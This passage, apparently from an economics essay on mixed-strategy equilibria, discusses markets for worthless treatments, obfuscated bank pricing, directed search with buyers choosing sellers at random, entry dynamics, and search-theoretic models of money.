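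The range of prices doesn't shrink as the market grows either, since some sellers always ask for nearly £1, but such high prices become rare. With 100 buyers and an average of 100 sellers, about 9% of sellers ask more than 60p. With 10,000 of each, about 1% do. Uncertainty about the number of sellers can therefore explain a wide spread of prices in a small market, but hardly in a large one.

### The market for quacks

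In the models so far, buyers know what the good is worth to them. Spiegler (2006), in *The market for quacks*, studies a market where n healers sell a worthless treatment. Patients recover with probability α whether or not they pay for it. If patients chose rationally, no healer would have any customers.

Each of these patients instead judges each healer by one story from a former client. The patient believes that the treatment always works if that client recovered, and that it never works otherwise. Each patient then goes to the cheapest healer with a success story, or to nobody if there are no success stories.

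Suppose a recovery is worth £100 to a patient. A healer who charges p attracts a patient if the patient has heard a success story about that healer, which has probability α, and no rival is both recommended and cheaper. Each rival fails to be both with probability 1 − αF(p). At £100, a healer attracts only patients who have heard no other success story. Writing p as a fraction of £100, the equal-profit condition is

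p × α(1 − αF(p))^(n − 1) = α(1 − α)^(n − 1),

and so F(p) = (1/α) × [1 − (1 − α)/p^(1/(n − 1))].

The more general price formula in Szech (2011), *Welfare in Markets where Consumers Rely on Word of Mouth*, reduces to this one when all healers are equally good. The lowest price is (1 − α)^(n − 1) times the highest. With three healers (n = 3) and one patient in five recovering (α = 0.2), prices run from £64 to £100. Spiegler proved that this equilibrium is unique, and Johnen and Ronayne's condition shows that it is unique because some patients always hear exactly two success stories.

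Since the treatment does nothing, patients lose whatever they pay. The average loss per patient, including those who don't go to a healer, is nα(1 − α)^(n − 1), again as a fraction of £100. For a recovery rate of one in five, the figures are as follows.

| Healers | Patients who pay for treatment | Average price they pay | Average loss over all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | £100 | £20 |
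| 2 | 36% | £89 | £32 |
| 3 | 49% | £79 | £38 |
| 5 | 67% | £61 | £41 |
| 10 | 89% | £30 | £27 |
| 20 | 99% | £6 | £6 |

More healers mean lower prices, but also more success stories, so more patients pay for treatment. At first the extra patients outweigh the lower prices, and the loss doubles between one healer and five. Beyond five healers, most patients have heard several success stories, and competition lowers prices faster than the number of paying patients grows.

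The loss is £100 times the share of patients who have heard exactly one success story. Together, the healers earn what they would if they all charged £100 and treated only those patients, just as Varian's shops earn what they would from their captive customers alone. Adding a healer to the existing n raises this share if n is below (1 − α)/α and lowers it if n is above. If at least half of all patients recover, a second healer never increases the loss, and further ones reduce it.

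With two or more healers, the loss also rises and then falls as the recovery rate increases. It is small when hardly anyone recovers, because there are few success stories to attract patients, and small again when nearly everyone recovers, because nearly every healer comes recommended and prices are close to zero.

(Patients might also hear a story about someone who stayed at home, and stay at home themselves if that person recovered. This would multiply the number of paying patients by 1 − α, but it would not change the prices or the effect of adding healers.)

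A large number of competitors eventually protects these patients, because all the healers are equally useless and only the price matters. It may not protect them if healers differ. In *Becoming a bad doctor* (Szech 2011), doctors choose their success rate before they set prices, at no cost, up to some maximum. Patients don't recover without treatment in this version. If the maximum is 90%, a single doctor chooses 90%, but when there are two doctors, one chooses 90% and the other 50%.

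The second doctor benefits from having a lower success rate than the first. In the pricing equilibrium, a doctor with the lower success rate α earns α(1 − α), which is greatest at one half. A higher rate would bring more recommendations, but it would also increase price competition because more of the rival's patients would have two recommended doctors to choose from. A monopolist cures 81% of patients, since nine in ten hear a success story and nine in ten of those recover. With two doctors, the share cured is about 71%, because many patients choose the cheaper doctor, who is usually the worse one.

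### Banks with free accounts and expensive overdrafts

In these models each seller has one price at a time, but banks and insurers sell many services and can make some cheap and others expensive. Spiegler (2005), in *Competition over Agents with Boundedly Rational Expectations*, assumes that customers can't evaluate all of these services. Each customer picks one service at random and joins the bank with the best terms for it. The customer then uses the bank's other services too, on whatever terms the bank has set.

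Say each service is worth £1, and the bank decides how much of that pound to leave to the customer. A bank's strategy is a distribution of these amounts across its services. Its profit per potential customer is

(1 − the average amount it leaves to customers) × (the probability that a customer chooses it).

Unlike a mixed strategy, which can never earn more than the best of its actions, the bank's distribution affects both factors, so its profit depends on the square of the probabilities. A generous offer on one service attracts customers, and the bank profits from them on the others.

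Spiegler gives an example with three banks, two of which spread their offers evenly between £0 and £1. If the third leaves customers an amount a on every service, it beats both rivals with probability a², so it makes (1 − a)a². This is at most 14.8p, when a is two thirds. If it instead gives away a share a of its services and charges £1 for the rest, it still leaves customers a on average, but it wins whenever the service a customer checks is free. It then makes (1 − a)a, which is 25p when a is one half.

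There is a unique symmetric equilibrium, in which customers get exactly half of the value on average, however many banks there are. The terms become more uneven as the number of banks grows. With two banks, the offers are spread evenly from £0 to £1. With three, 38% of services are free and customers get between nothing and 57p on each of the others. With six, nearly half are free and customers get at most about 10p on each of the others.

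In Varian's equilibrium, a shop that charged the same price every week would lose nothing as long as its rivals did not change their pricing. The same is true of a bank that offered 50p on every service if there are only two or three banks. With four banks, the best uniform offer earns about 13% less than the equilibrium distribution, so each bank has a strict reason to vary its terms. Firms never have such a reason in an ordinary mixed equilibrium.

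The model also applies to a plumber who charges a different amount on every visit. A new customer hears what one friend paid, but the plumber draws a new random price for the customer's own visit. The plumber can then strictly prefer random prices to any fixed price.

These results depend on customers choosing which service to check without knowing which they will end up using. If they knew they would use only overdrafts, they would compare overdrafts, and the banks would compete the profit away. Spiegler also notes that if everyone checks the same few important terms, such as the main interest rate, firms compete hard on those and can still exploit customers on everything else.

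Customers can even end up worse off than if they had stayed out of the market. Suppose they already have an alternative that they know gives them 70p per service. In the symmetric equilibrium, each bank gives away half of its services and charges the full £1 for the other half. With five banks, 31 in 32 customers find a free service at one of them, switch to that bank, and get an average of 50p per service instead of 70p.

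Both of Spiegler's models belong to a larger literature on how firms make their offers hard to compare. Spiegler's 2016 review, *Choice Complexity and Market Competition*, describes two main kinds of model. In one, a firm chooses how to present its offer separately from the offer itself, for example by quoting a price in an unfamiliar format. In the other, the offer has many parts and the firm makes some much better than others, as the banks do, so that rivals seldom beat it on every part. In both, firms tend to respond to stronger competition by making comparison harder, which reduces the benefit to consumers. They may respond to regulation in a similar way, so a rule can help consumers less than it would if firms did not adjust.

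## Directed search: buyers who choose sellers at random

Varian's shops can serve everybody who turns up, so all the informed buyers go to the cheapest one. A person selling one house can't do that, and neither can an employer with one vacancy. A buyer who sees a low price for a house has to consider how many other people have seen it, because only one of them will get the house. In models of directed search, buyers see the posted prices and then choose which seller to visit. Burdett, Shi and Wright's 2001 model is a standard example. Its buyers know every price and are uncertain only about which sellers the other buyers will visit.

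### Two buyers and two sellers

Sellers A and B each have one unit of a good, which costs them nothing to supply. Each of two buyers wants one unit and values it at £1. The sellers post prices a and b, in pounds, at the same time. The buyers see both prices, and each visits one seller without knowing where the other is going. If both visit the same seller, the seller chooses one of them at random to buy the good, and the other gets nothing.

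We start with the buyers. Suppose A charges 50p and B charges 60p. The buyers can split up in two ways, and both are equilibria: the buyer at B gains 40p for certain, and would have only an even chance of gaining 50p by moving to A. There is also an equilibrium in which each buyer visits A with the same probability x. A buyer at A then competes with the other buyer with probability x, and a buyer at B does so with probability 1 − x. The indifference condition is

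(1 − x/2)(1 − a) = ((1 + x)/2)(1 − b), and so x = (1 + b − 2a)/(2 − a − b).

At prices of 50p and 60p, each buyer goes to A two times out of three, and a visit to either seller is worth 33p on average. Buyers have these three possibilities whenever the prices are close enough. But if one seller's price is more than halfway from the other's price to £1, both buyers go to the cheaper seller, because an even chance of buying there is worth more than being certain to buy from the more expensive one.

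Now suppose buyers always randomise when the prices are close. Seller A makes a sale unless both buyers go to B, so A's expected profit is a × [1 − (1 − x)²]. If B charges 50p, A faces the following choices.

| A's price | Chance that a given buyer visits A | Chance that A sells | A's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30p | 75% | 94% | 28.1p |
| 40p | 64% | 87% | 34.7p |
| 50p | 50% | 75% | 37.5p |
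| 60p | 33% | 56% | 33.3p |
| 70p | 12.5% | 23% | 16.4p |

A's best price is also 50p. A's best reply to a price of b is (1 + b)(2 − b)/(7 − 5b), which equals b only at 1/2 and at 1. The second solution is not an equilibrium, because if B charges £1, A can charge a penny less and be sure of a sale. In the symmetric equilibrium, both sellers charge 50p and each buyer is equally likely to choose either seller. Both buyers choose the same seller half of the time, so on average there are 1.5 trades out of a possible two. Each of the four people trades with probability 3/4 and expects to gain 37.5p.

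The price stays above cost, whereas competition would drive it down to cost if each seller could serve both buyers. When A cuts its price from 50p to 49p, each buyer's probability of visiting A rises only from 50% to about 51.5%, because a buyer who was sure the other would go to A would rather be the only buyer at B.

### Prices that rest on a threat

If the buyers split up instead, both goods sell every time. Suppose they do so when both sellers charge 50p. If they kept splitting up whatever the sellers charged, A could raise the price to just under 75p and still be certain of a sale. To discourage this, the buyers can split up while both sellers charge the expected price, and randomise as soon as either seller changes it. *Directed search and competitive search equilibrium*, a survey of the field by Wright, Kircher and colleagues (2021), describes threats of this kind. The threat is credible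 because randomising is also an equilibrium between the buyers, and it hurts the seller because buyers who randomise sometimes both go to the other seller.

A seller who faces this threat can make at most (1 + b)²/(4(2 − b)) by changing the price, where b is the rival's price. A common price is therefore an equilibrium if it is at least as large as this expression, which holds for every price from 20p to £1. At 20p, for example, a seller's best deviation is to charge 36p. Each buyer then visits that seller with probability 1/3, so the good sells with probability 5/9 and the seller makes 20p on average, the same as before. Unequal prices, such as 60p and 70p, can also be an equilibrium. At £1 the buyers don't need a threat, because each seller is already certain to sell at the highest price anyone will pay.

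This is the continuum of prices that led economists to restrict attention to the symmetric equilibrium.

### Larger markets

With n buyers and m identical sellers, each buyer visits each seller with probability 1/m in the symmetric equilibrium. All n buyers miss a given seller with probability (1 − 1/m)^n, so the average number of trades is

m[1 − (1 − 1/m)^n].

Economists call this a matching function, because it gives the number of trades for any number of buyers and sellers. Many older models of the labour market assume such a function. Here it follows from the buyers' choices, and it equals the average number of urns that contain at least one ball after n balls land at random in m urns.

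To find the price, suppose one seller deviates, and each buyer now visits that seller with probability x. The seller expects nx visitors and makes a sale with probability 1 − (1 − x)^n, so a visitor gets the good with probability [1 − (1 − x)^n]/(nx). The other m − 1 sellers share the remaining visits equally. The buyers' indifference between the deviating seller and the rest determines how quickly x falls as that seller's price rises. No seller wants to deviate when the common price is

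p = P₂/(P₂ + (1 − 1/m)P₁),

where P₁ is the chance that a seller gets exactly one visitor, (n/m)(1 − 1/m)^(n−1), and P₂ is the chance of two or more, 1 − (1 − 1/m)^n − P₁. If supplying the good has a cost, the price becomes an average of that cost and the buyers' valuation. Wright and colleagues describe the weights as the chance of one visitor and the chance of more than one, which is exactly right only in the limit, where the factor 1 − 1/m disappears. In a large market, the price in pounds is thus the probability that a seller who has a customer has another one waiting.

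With equal numbers of buyers and sellers, the outcomes are as follows.

| Buyers and sellers, each | Price | Share who trade | Buyer's expected gain | Seller's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | £0.500 | 75.0% | 37.5p | 37.5p |
| 10 | £0.431 | 65.1% | 37.1p | 28.1p |
| 100 | £0.419 | 63.4% | 36.8p | 26.6p |
| No limit | £0.418 | 63.2% | 36.8p | 26.4p |

Enlarging the market lowers the price but makes buyers more likely to miss the sellers with no other customers, so buyers' expected payoff barely changes. Outcomes in a market of ten are already close to the large-market limit.

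The price also responds smoothly to the ratio of buyers to sellers. With 100 sellers and no frictions, the price would jump from zero to £1 as the number of buyers rose from 99 to 101, because the side with fewer people takes the whole gain from trade. In the symmetric equilibrium, it rises from 41.6p to 42.3p.

The number of trades depends on how the units are divided among sellers, as well as on the numbers of buyers and units. Burdett and colleagues let some sellers have two units, and found that fewer buyers find their chosen seller sold out when fewer sellers hold the same stock. In a large market with as many units as buyers, 63% of the units sell if each seller has one and 73% if each has two. In a labour market, unemployment can therefore be higher when small firms account for more of the same number of vacancies. The number of trades can also depend on who posts the prices. With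 200 buyers and 100 sellers, there are about 87 trades on average if the sellers post prices and the buyers choose where to go, but 79 if the buyers post prices and the sellers choose.

### Taking buyers' expected gains as given

The exact calculation is awkward when sellers differ, because one seller's price affects the number of visits to all the others. A common shortcut, which Wright and colleagues trace to Montgomery's work in 1991, is to assume that buyers can always get an expected gain V elsewhere, and that no single seller can change V. A seller then chooses a price, knowing that buyers will arrive until a visit is worth exactly V. The seller's profit is the chance of a sale, 1 − (1 − x)^n, minus the visitors' total expected gain, nxV. It is highest where (1 − x)^(n−1) = V.

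With two buyers and two sellers, the shortcut gives V = 50p and a price of 33p instead of the correct 50p. Suppose both sellers charge 33⅓p and A considers raising its price to 41⅔p. Under the shortcut, a visit to A must still be worth 50p to a buyer, so each buyer visits A only 29% of the time and A's expected profit falls from 25p to about 20p. But buyers who leave A can only go to B, which becomes more crowded. This lowers the value of a visit to B to 47p, so buyers accept 47p at A as well and visit it 40% of the time. A's expected profit therefore rises to nearly 27p. Because the shortcut ignores this crowding, it overstates how sensitive demand is to price and predicts too low a price.

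In a market with many sellers, the buyers who leave one of them spread out over all the rest and hardly affect anybody. The shortcut gives 40.5p for ten buyers and ten sellers, against the correct 43.1p, and 41.7p for a hundred of each, against 41.9p. In the limit both methods give

p = 1 − k/(e^k − 1),

where k is the number of buyers per seller.

Peters's *Unobservable Heterogeneity in Directed Search* restates a 2000 theorem that justifies the shortcut more generally, for workers who choose among posted wages. As the market grows, the profit of a firm that changes its wage approaches the profit calculated with the shortcut, even if firms differ and offer many different wages. Galenianos and Kircher's *On the Game‐Theoretic Foundations of Competitive Search Equilibrium* (2012) extends this convergence result to general assumptions about production and matching. It also proves that the finite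 market has an equilibrium in which firms don't randomise.

Such theorems are necessary because the large game alone can't determine the price. In a continuum, a single seller has size zero, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't specify how buyers respond when such a seller changes price. One alternative is to add a small group of artificial sellers who post every possible price, work out how buyers respond, and let the group's size go to zero. Another is to assume that market makers set up separate markets, each with its own price and ratio of buyers to sellers. *On the Foundations of Competitive Search Equilibrium with and without Market Makers* (2021) finds that this approach is equivalent to competition between sellers when each buyer visits only one seller, but not always when buyers visit several.

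In a small market, the shortcut can lead to wrong conclusions about policy as well as price. It implies that the market is efficient even if sellers have different costs. In the exact solution, low-cost sellers raise their prices by more than high-cost sellers, so too many buyers go to the high-cost ones. Wright and colleagues note that a price ceiling can correct this. The effect of information can also change. In Lester's 2011 model, some buyers see the prices and others visit a seller at random. When more buyers become informed, prices in a small market can rise, contrary to Varian's model and others like it, while prices in a large market stay the same.

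### Waste that doesn't average out

In the road game, random choices hurt drivers very little because only the share of traffic on each road matters to them. A buyer in directed search, by contrast, cares how many others visit the same seller. With equal numbers of buyers and sellers, each seller gets one visitor on average, but the actual number stays random however large the market is. In a large market, about 37% of sellers get no visitors, 37% get one and 26% get more than one.

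So 37% of buyers leave with nothing, while 37% of sellers still have their goods. Economists call this loss of trade a coordination friction. Each of these buyers has ex post regret, because a seller with no customers would have served them and left them 58p better off. In the road example, the typical regret halves when the number of drivers quadruples, but here neither the share of disappointed buyers nor the size of their loss shrinks as the market grows.

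The totals are still easy to predict. With 10,000 buyers and 10,000 sellers, the average number of trades is 6,321, and the actual number is within about 60 of that 95% of the time. The large game therefore describes the market accurately, including the failure of more than a third of the possible trades.

This also makes the choice of equilibrium far more important. Cabral's theorem, in which the pure and mixed equilibria of a large game lead to nearly the same outcome, applies when payoffs depend on population shares, which is not the case here. Buyers who choose sellers at random complete 63% of the trades, whereas they would complete all of them if they divided themselves among the sellers. Kalai's theorem, which allowed players to see some of each other's choices, does not apply either, because one extra buyer at a seller's door can halve a buyer's chance of getting the good, and a buyer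 who could see the queue would often go elsewhere.

If sellers have to pay to enter a large market, the symmetric equilibrium has the best possible number of sellers, given that the buyers don't coordinate. Adding one more seller raises the average number of trades by 1 − e^(−k) − ke^(−k), which is also that seller's expected profit in pounds, so sellers enter exactly as long as the extra trades are worth the cost of entry.

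### Reasons to expect buyers to randomise

The usual reason for assuming that buyers don't coordinate is that they, like the 300 drivers, are strangers with no obvious way to agree on one arrangement out of so many. Wright and colleagues accept that this argument is weaker with two buyers and two sellers, where coordination may be reasonable.

Coordination could also make both buyers and both sellers better off than in the symmetric equilibrium, where each buyer expects 37.5p. This happens if the buyers split up at any common price between 37.5p and 62.5p. At 50p, for example, all four people expect 50p. Wright and colleagues point out that the buyers prefer the symmetric equilibrium to splitting up at £1, where they get nothing, but £1 is the worst of the coordinated prices for buyers. Two regular customers of two shops might well come to split up at a price that benefits everyone.

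Acquiring regular shops would not be enough, though. Suppose each buyer stays loyal to one seller as long as the other seller isn't worth the risk of a collision. Each seller can then raise the price to halfway between the rival's price and £1. The rival does the same, and £1 is the only price at which neither wants to go higher. (The reasoning resembles Diamond's, although these buyers know all the prices.) The price stays at 50p only if both buyers abandon their regular shops and start choosing at random when one seller raises the price by a penny.

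Such a threat doesn't work well if sellers sometimes post prices that are off by a fraction of a penny in either direction. If any error sets off the threat, buyers will spend nearly all their time randomising. If buyers overlook errors of up to a penny, a seller can add a penny without losing a customer, then add another once buyers expect the new price. Small errors therefore undermine the coordinated prices below £1 that depend on a threat, but they do much less to rule out loyal buyers who pay close to £1.

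Loertscher and Bland (2012), in *Monotonicity, Non-Participation, and Directed Search Equilibria*, rule out both with two assumptions about buyers, neither of which is that buyers can't coordinate. The first is that a buyer never becomes more likely to visit a seller because that seller has raised the price. The threats violate this assumption. At the coordinated price of 20p, seller B's regular buyer never visits A, but if A raises the price to 36p, the threat requires that buyer to visit A a third of the time. The second assumption is that buyers stay at home if they would gain nothing from a visit, no matter what the other buyers did. At a price of £1 nobody comes, which rules out that equilibrium as well. If the sellers don't randomise, only the symmetric kind of equilibrium remains.

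The assumption about price rises doesn't follow from self-interest. Once A's regular customer starts dividing their visits between the two sellers, A is less crowded, so the other buyer has a good reason to try it despite the higher price. Loertscher and Bland's result is best read as a claim about people's habits, that they don't respond to a price rise by visiting more often. This seems plausible for most shoppers.

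Norman reaches the symmetric equilibrium differently, by making the number of buyers uncertain. Suppose there are two sellers, and the number of buyers has a Poisson distribution with a mean of two. Half of the potential buyers wear blue and half wear red, which doesn't affect anybody's payoff. If the buyers try to coordinate by colour, with blue going to seller A and red to seller B, the number of visitors to each seller is Poisson with a mean of one. The distribution is the same if every buyer ignores the colours and tosses a coin. Either way, a seller has no customers 37% of the time, and a buyer has the same chance of getting the good.

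Norman proves that this holds for any number of colours and any posted prices. Buyers can follow complicated patterns, but every equilibrium pattern gives everybody the same payoff as the one in which all buyers use the same strategy. Buyers therefore can't punish a seller by switching patterns, so the continuum of prices disappears. With two sellers and an average of two buyers, the only price is 59p. This is higher than the 50p for exactly two buyers, because a buyer who is in the market now expects two rivals instead of one. With ten sellers and an average of ten buyers, the price is 44p, and in the limit it is again 42p.

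The result doesn't depend heavily on the exact Poisson distribution. Suppose a town has two sellers and 100 residents, each of whom wants the good in a given week with probability 2%. If 50 residents always go to one seller and 50 to the other, each seller has no customers in 36.4% of weeks. If they all choose at random, each seller has none in 36.6% of weeks. Coordination gains them almost nothing because a seller's regular customers may still all come in the same week, or none may come. But if the town has two residents and both want the good every week, coordination ensures that they never choose the same seller.

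This condition seems to me too strong for a corner shop with a few daily customers, but it fits houses, used cars and jobs, which most people look for only occasionally. The argument is also more satisfying than one based on the difficulty of coordination, since it doesn't require anybody to fail at something they want to do.

Uncertainty about the number of firms also makes entry easier to model. When the set of firms is fixed and known, a firm earns more if its rivals did not expect it to enter, because they have set their prices for a market with fewer firms. As a result, there is often no equilibrium in which each firm definitely enters or definitely stays out. If the number of potential sellers is Poisson, they can all enter with the same probability, at which expected profit just covers the cost of entry.

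### Sellers who direct their buyers

So far, each seller has posted a single price. Coles and Eeckhout (2003), in *Indeterminacy and directed search*, let sellers post prices that depend on how many buyers turn up. With two identical buyers and two identical sellers, there are then many symmetric equilibria. In all of them a lone visitor pays 50p, but the price when both buyers arrive can be anything from zero to £1. Each buyer still chooses a seller by tossing a coin, and there are still 1.5 trades on average, but the division of the gains varies. Each seller expects 25p if the price for two visitors is zero, 37.5p if it is 50p, and 50p if it is £1, the price an auction between the two buyers would produce.

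Charging more when both buyers come makes price cuts less tempting. If A lowers its price for a lone visitor, buyers move from B to A. Those who still visit B are then more likely to be alone there and pay B's lower price, which wins back some of the customers. If the price for two visitors is zero, this effect vanishes, because a buyer then expects 50p at B whether or not the other buyer comes. With two buyers, the shortcut is exactly right only in this case.

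Later work has found ways to remove this indeterminacy. Wright and colleagues report that if buyers dislike risk, sellers in the only equilibrium charge the same price however many buyers turn up. In large markets, everyone also gets the same payoff from auctions as from posted prices. There is an exception when sellers can charge an unlimited fee to visitors who leave without the good. A market of any size then has an equilibrium in which sellers take the entire gain from trade.

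None of these offers prevents identical buyers from choosing the same seller. Coles and Eeckhout (2000), in *Heterogeneity as a Coordination Device*, show that sellers can prevent this if the buyers differ even slightly. Suppose one buyer values the good at £1.10 and the other at £1. A seller can then make an offer that treats them differently when both arrive, such as an auction. Identical buyers who randomise must visit a seller with the same probability, and the seller's profit is highest when that probability is between 0 and 1. If the buyers differ, the seller's profit is linear in each buyer's probability of visiting, so it is highest when each one either comes for certain or stays away. Each seller therefore aims to attract one particular buyer, and both goods sell.

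If the sellers are identical and neither makes offers they would regret having to honour, each holds an auction with a minimum price of £1. The winner pays the higher of that minimum and the losing bid. The buyer with the higher valuation gains 10p at either seller and the other buyer gains nothing at either, so neither has a reason to prefer the seller meant for them. Coles and Eeckhout have to assume that each buyer chooses that seller anyway.

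The problem disappears if the goods differ as well. Suppose A's good is worth £2 to the first buyer and £1.50 to the second, while B's is worth £1.20 to the first and £1 to the second. The first buyer values A's good 80p more than B's, and the second values it only 50p more. In equilibrium A charges £1.80, and B holds an auction with a minimum price of £1. The first buyer gains 20p at A, the same as from outbidding the other buyer at B, and A can break the tie by charging a penny less. The second buyer won't pay £1.80 for something worth £1.50, and goes to B. Coles and Eeckhout extend the result to any equal number of buyers and sellers.

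This is an alternative to random choice, but it requires sellers to know exactly which valuations are present in the market, though not which buyer has which. The valuations must also all be different, because two buyers with the same valuation would face the original problem with each other. Norman's uncertain numbers would make both conditions hard to meet.

Differences between people don't remove the randomness when this information is missing. In the main model of *Unobservable Heterogeneity in Directed Search*, each worker's quality is an independent random draw that firms see only after the worker applies. Each firm posts one wage and hires its best applicant. Peters shows that workers can't sort themselves in equilibrium, with the best applying to the highest wages and the rest applying lower down. If they did, the weakest worker applying at some high wage would get the job only if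 nobody better applied there. A slightly weaker worker who applied at that wage would get the job in the same circumstances. At any lower wage, this worker would face more competition than the first worker would, so they would want to apply at the high wage too. In equilibrium, nearly all workers randomise. Each has a lowest acceptable wage, which is higher for better workers, and in a large market applies with almost equal probability to every firm that pays more.

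## Which mixed equilibria survive trial and error

In a mixed equilibrium, every action in use does equally well, so nobody has a reason to change. But real drivers and firms rarely start in exactly the right proportions, and hardly anyone solves for a probability like 298/897. If they reach an equilibrium at all, they probably get there by trying things and moving towards whatever does better. This process leads towards some mixed equilibria and away from others.

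When there are only two actions, a mixed equilibrium survives trial and error if an action's payoff relative to the other falls when slightly too many people choose it. People then leave that action, and the population returns to equilibrium. If the relative payoff rises instead, more people join and the population moves further away.

### A simple rule for switching

Suppose that every day some people switch to the action that paid more the day before, and that more of them switch when the difference is larger. In the large two-road game, let the share x on road a change each day by a tenth of the difference in travel times, in hours:

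new x = x − 0.1 × [2x − (1 − x)] = x − 0.3 × (x − 1/3).

If half of the drivers start on road a, their share falls to 45% the next day, then to 41.5% and 39%. The distance from one third shrinks by 30% a day.

When people follow the same rule but prefer the fuller of two nightclubs, a departure from an even split grows. If 51% of them go to one club on Monday, more go there on Tuesday, and the share keeps rising.

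The rule assumes that people adjust gradually. If every driver took whichever road was quicker yesterday, they would all be on road a one day and all on road b the next. With gradual adjustment and two actions, the details of the rule hardly matter, because the share of people taking the better action always grows. The details can matter a lot when there are many actions, as when firms choose prices.

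### Market entry

Suppose N identical firms each decide whether to enter a market. A firm that stays out earns zero. A firm that enters earns c − m, where c is the market's capacity and m is the number of entrants. Each entrant therefore lowers every other entrant's profit by 1.

If all firms enter with probability p, a firm that enters expects to be one of 1 + (N − 1)p firms in the market. The indifference condition is therefore

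c − 1 − (N − 1)p = 0, and so p = (c − 1)/(N − 1).

With 20 firms and a capacity of 8, each firm enters with probability 7/19, or about 37%. On average 7.4 firms enter, with a standard deviation of 2.2. In the pure equilibria, either 7 or 8 firms enter, and random entry produces one of those numbers about 35% of the time.

The mixed equilibrium in this market survives trial and error. If every firm entered with probability 1/2, an entrant would expect to lose 2.5, so firms would start to enter less often. If every firm entered with probability 1/4, an entrant would expect to gain 2.25, so firms would start to enter more often.

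But the firms need not keep the same probability. If firm A starts to enter slightly more often than 7/19 and firm B less often by the same amount, the other 18 firms still face the same expected number of entrants. But A now meets B less often, so entering is more profitable for A than staying out. B meets A more often, so it does better to stay out. A therefore enters even more often, and B even less. Between any two firms, the one with the higher probability of entry expects more profit from entering, by an amount equal to the difference in their probabilities.

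Small accidental differences therefore grow until some firms always enter and others never do. Duffy and Hopkins derive this long-run outcome from learning theory for games of this kind.

The first effect is much stronger than the second. If all 20 firms raise their probability of entering by one percentage point, the expected profit from entering falls by 0.19. If A raises its probability by one point and B lowers its own by one, A's expected profit from entering rises by only 0.01. The number of entrants should therefore settle well before the firms settle into roles. With thousands of firms, the second effect may be too weak to notice, and in the large game it is zero. Trial and error thus supports the predicted number of entrants but gives much less support to the idea that all firms use the same strategy.

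### Entry over several periods

In *Entry dynamics with mixed strategies*, Dixit and Shapiro (1986) used symmetric mixed strategies to study entry as a process. Identical firms decide simultaneously whether to enter, and those that enter then compete by choosing quantities. Because the firms randomize, too many or too few often enter, so entry and exit can continue for some time.

*Entry and exit* (Kultti and Ylä-Nikkilä, 2025) calculates how long this might take. In one example, costs rise in a market with five firms, leaving room for only two. Each firm stays with the same probability, about 35%. If exactly two stay, the process ends. Otherwise all five choose again in the next period. The chance that exactly two stay is about 34%, so the process takes 3.0 periods on average.

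If costs then fall and the market again has room for five firms, many outside firms may want to enter. With 22 firms choosing, it takes 5.0 periods on average to get exactly five, and with 42 firms it takes 5.4. The market has too few firms for 58% of the adjustment after the fall in costs, compared with 43% after the rise.

The firms in this model draw lots until the number in each role happens to be right, and then keep those roles, without learning anything along the way. This works for a handful of firms but takes longer when there are many places to fill. The 300 drivers, for example, hit the exact split on about one morning in 20.

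Firms that look ahead complicate the adjustment test. Vettas, in *Entry, Exit and Coordination with Mixed Strategies*, finds that a place in the market becomes more valuable as the number of incumbents rises, until there is excess capacity. A one-period version of the 20-firm example shows how this can happen. Suppose j incumbents will stay and each outsider enters with probability q. The outsiders are indifferent when q = (7 − j)/(19 − j), for any j up to 7. An outsider who enters expects to earn zero. An incumbent expects 1 − q, because it faces the same market except that this outsider enters with probability q instead of for certain. The incumbent's expected payoff is 0.67 with one incumbent, 0.80 with four, and 1 with seven, when no outsider enters. With eight incumbents it drops to zero.

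More entry today lowers today's profit but can make a place in the market more valuable tomorrow. Vettas points out that economists often implicitly assume that payoffs move in only one direction as firms become more likely to enter. They need to check this assumption when a market lasts several periods.

### Money that people accept because others do

*A Search-Theoretic Approach to Monetary Economics* (Kiyotaki and Wright, 1993) explains why people give up useful goods for money that has no use of its own. In its account, barter requires a "double coincidence of wants": you have to find someone who has what you want and wants what you have.

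In the model, a continuum of people meet in pairs at random. A share M of them hold one unit of money each, the rest have a good to sell, and nobody can have both. When you meet a seller whose good you want, the seller wants your good with probability y. Let Π be the probability that a seller accepts money.

Rupert, Schindler and colleagues, in *The Search-Theoretic Approach to Monetary Economics*, set out the calculation. Measure time so that each person meets, on average, one person per period who makes something they want. Write u for the value of consuming a good, r for the rate at which people discount the future, and V₁ and V₀ for the lifetime value of holding money and of having a good to sell. If production costs nothing, then

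rV₁ = (1 − M)Π(u + V₀ − V₁)

rV₀ = (1 − M)yu + MΠ(V₁ − V₀).

The first line is the rate at which a money holder finds a willing seller, times the gain from buying. The second adds the gain from barter to the gain from selling for money. Subtracting one from the other gives

V₁ − V₀ = (1 − M)u(Π − y)/(r + Π).

Money is worth more than a good exactly when sellers are more likely to accept money (probability Π) than to want your good (probability y). There are three symmetric equilibria. In the first, nobody accepts money, so you are better off refusing it. In the second, everybody always accepts it, so you are better off accepting it too. In the third, everybody accepts it with probability y, so you are indifferent and may as well do the same.

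In an example where a quarter of people hold money and y is 20%, money becomes worth more than goods if acceptance rises from 20% to 25%. People who adjust by trial and error then accept it more often, until everyone does. A fall to 15% makes money worth less than goods, and eventually nobody accepts it. The equilibrium with partial acceptance is therefore unstable for the same reason as the even split between nightclubs. It also leaves people, on average, half as well off as they would be if everyone accepted money.

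The details of trade affect where the tipping point lies, and even whether there is one. If producing a good costs k, it rises to

y + rk/[(1 − M)(u − k)],

because a seller who takes money pays the cost now and consumes later. If r is 10% and the cost is half of u, the tipping point in the example is 33%. Rupert and colleagues also consider a version in which people who hold money can still produce and barter. If production costs nothing, any chance that others will accept money then makes it worth taking, and the equilibrium with partial acceptance disappears.

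### One person in five, or two in five

Kiyotaki and Wright thought their mixed equilibrium had an asymmetric counterpart in which a fraction y of people always accept money and the rest never do. It seems not to matter to a buyer whether every seller accepts money 20% of the time or 20% of people always accept it.

Wright (1999) showed in *A note on asymmetric and mixed strategy equilibria in the search-theoretic model* that the distinction between the two matters. People who accept money have nothing to sell while they hold it. People who refuse money always have goods to sell once they have spent any money they started with. People who accept money are therefore underrepresented among the sellers you meet.

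Let N be the share of people who always accept money. In the long run they hold all of it, so N − M of them have goods, out of 1 − M sellers in total. A buyer cares about the chance that a seller accepts money, so the equilibrium condition is

(N − M)/(1 − M) = y, and so N = y + (1 − y)M.

In the example, N is 40%, twice the probability in the mixed equilibrium. Everyone's payoff is the same in both.

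In a large game where people act once, a common mixed strategy can replace any division of identical players among pure strategies without changing the share taking each action. This fails in the search model because a person's strategy affects what they are holding when others meet them. In the working-paper version, *A Note on Purifying Mixed Strategy Equilibria in the Search Model* (1997), Wright concludes that mixed strategies are harder to replace with pure ones in dynamic games than in static ones.

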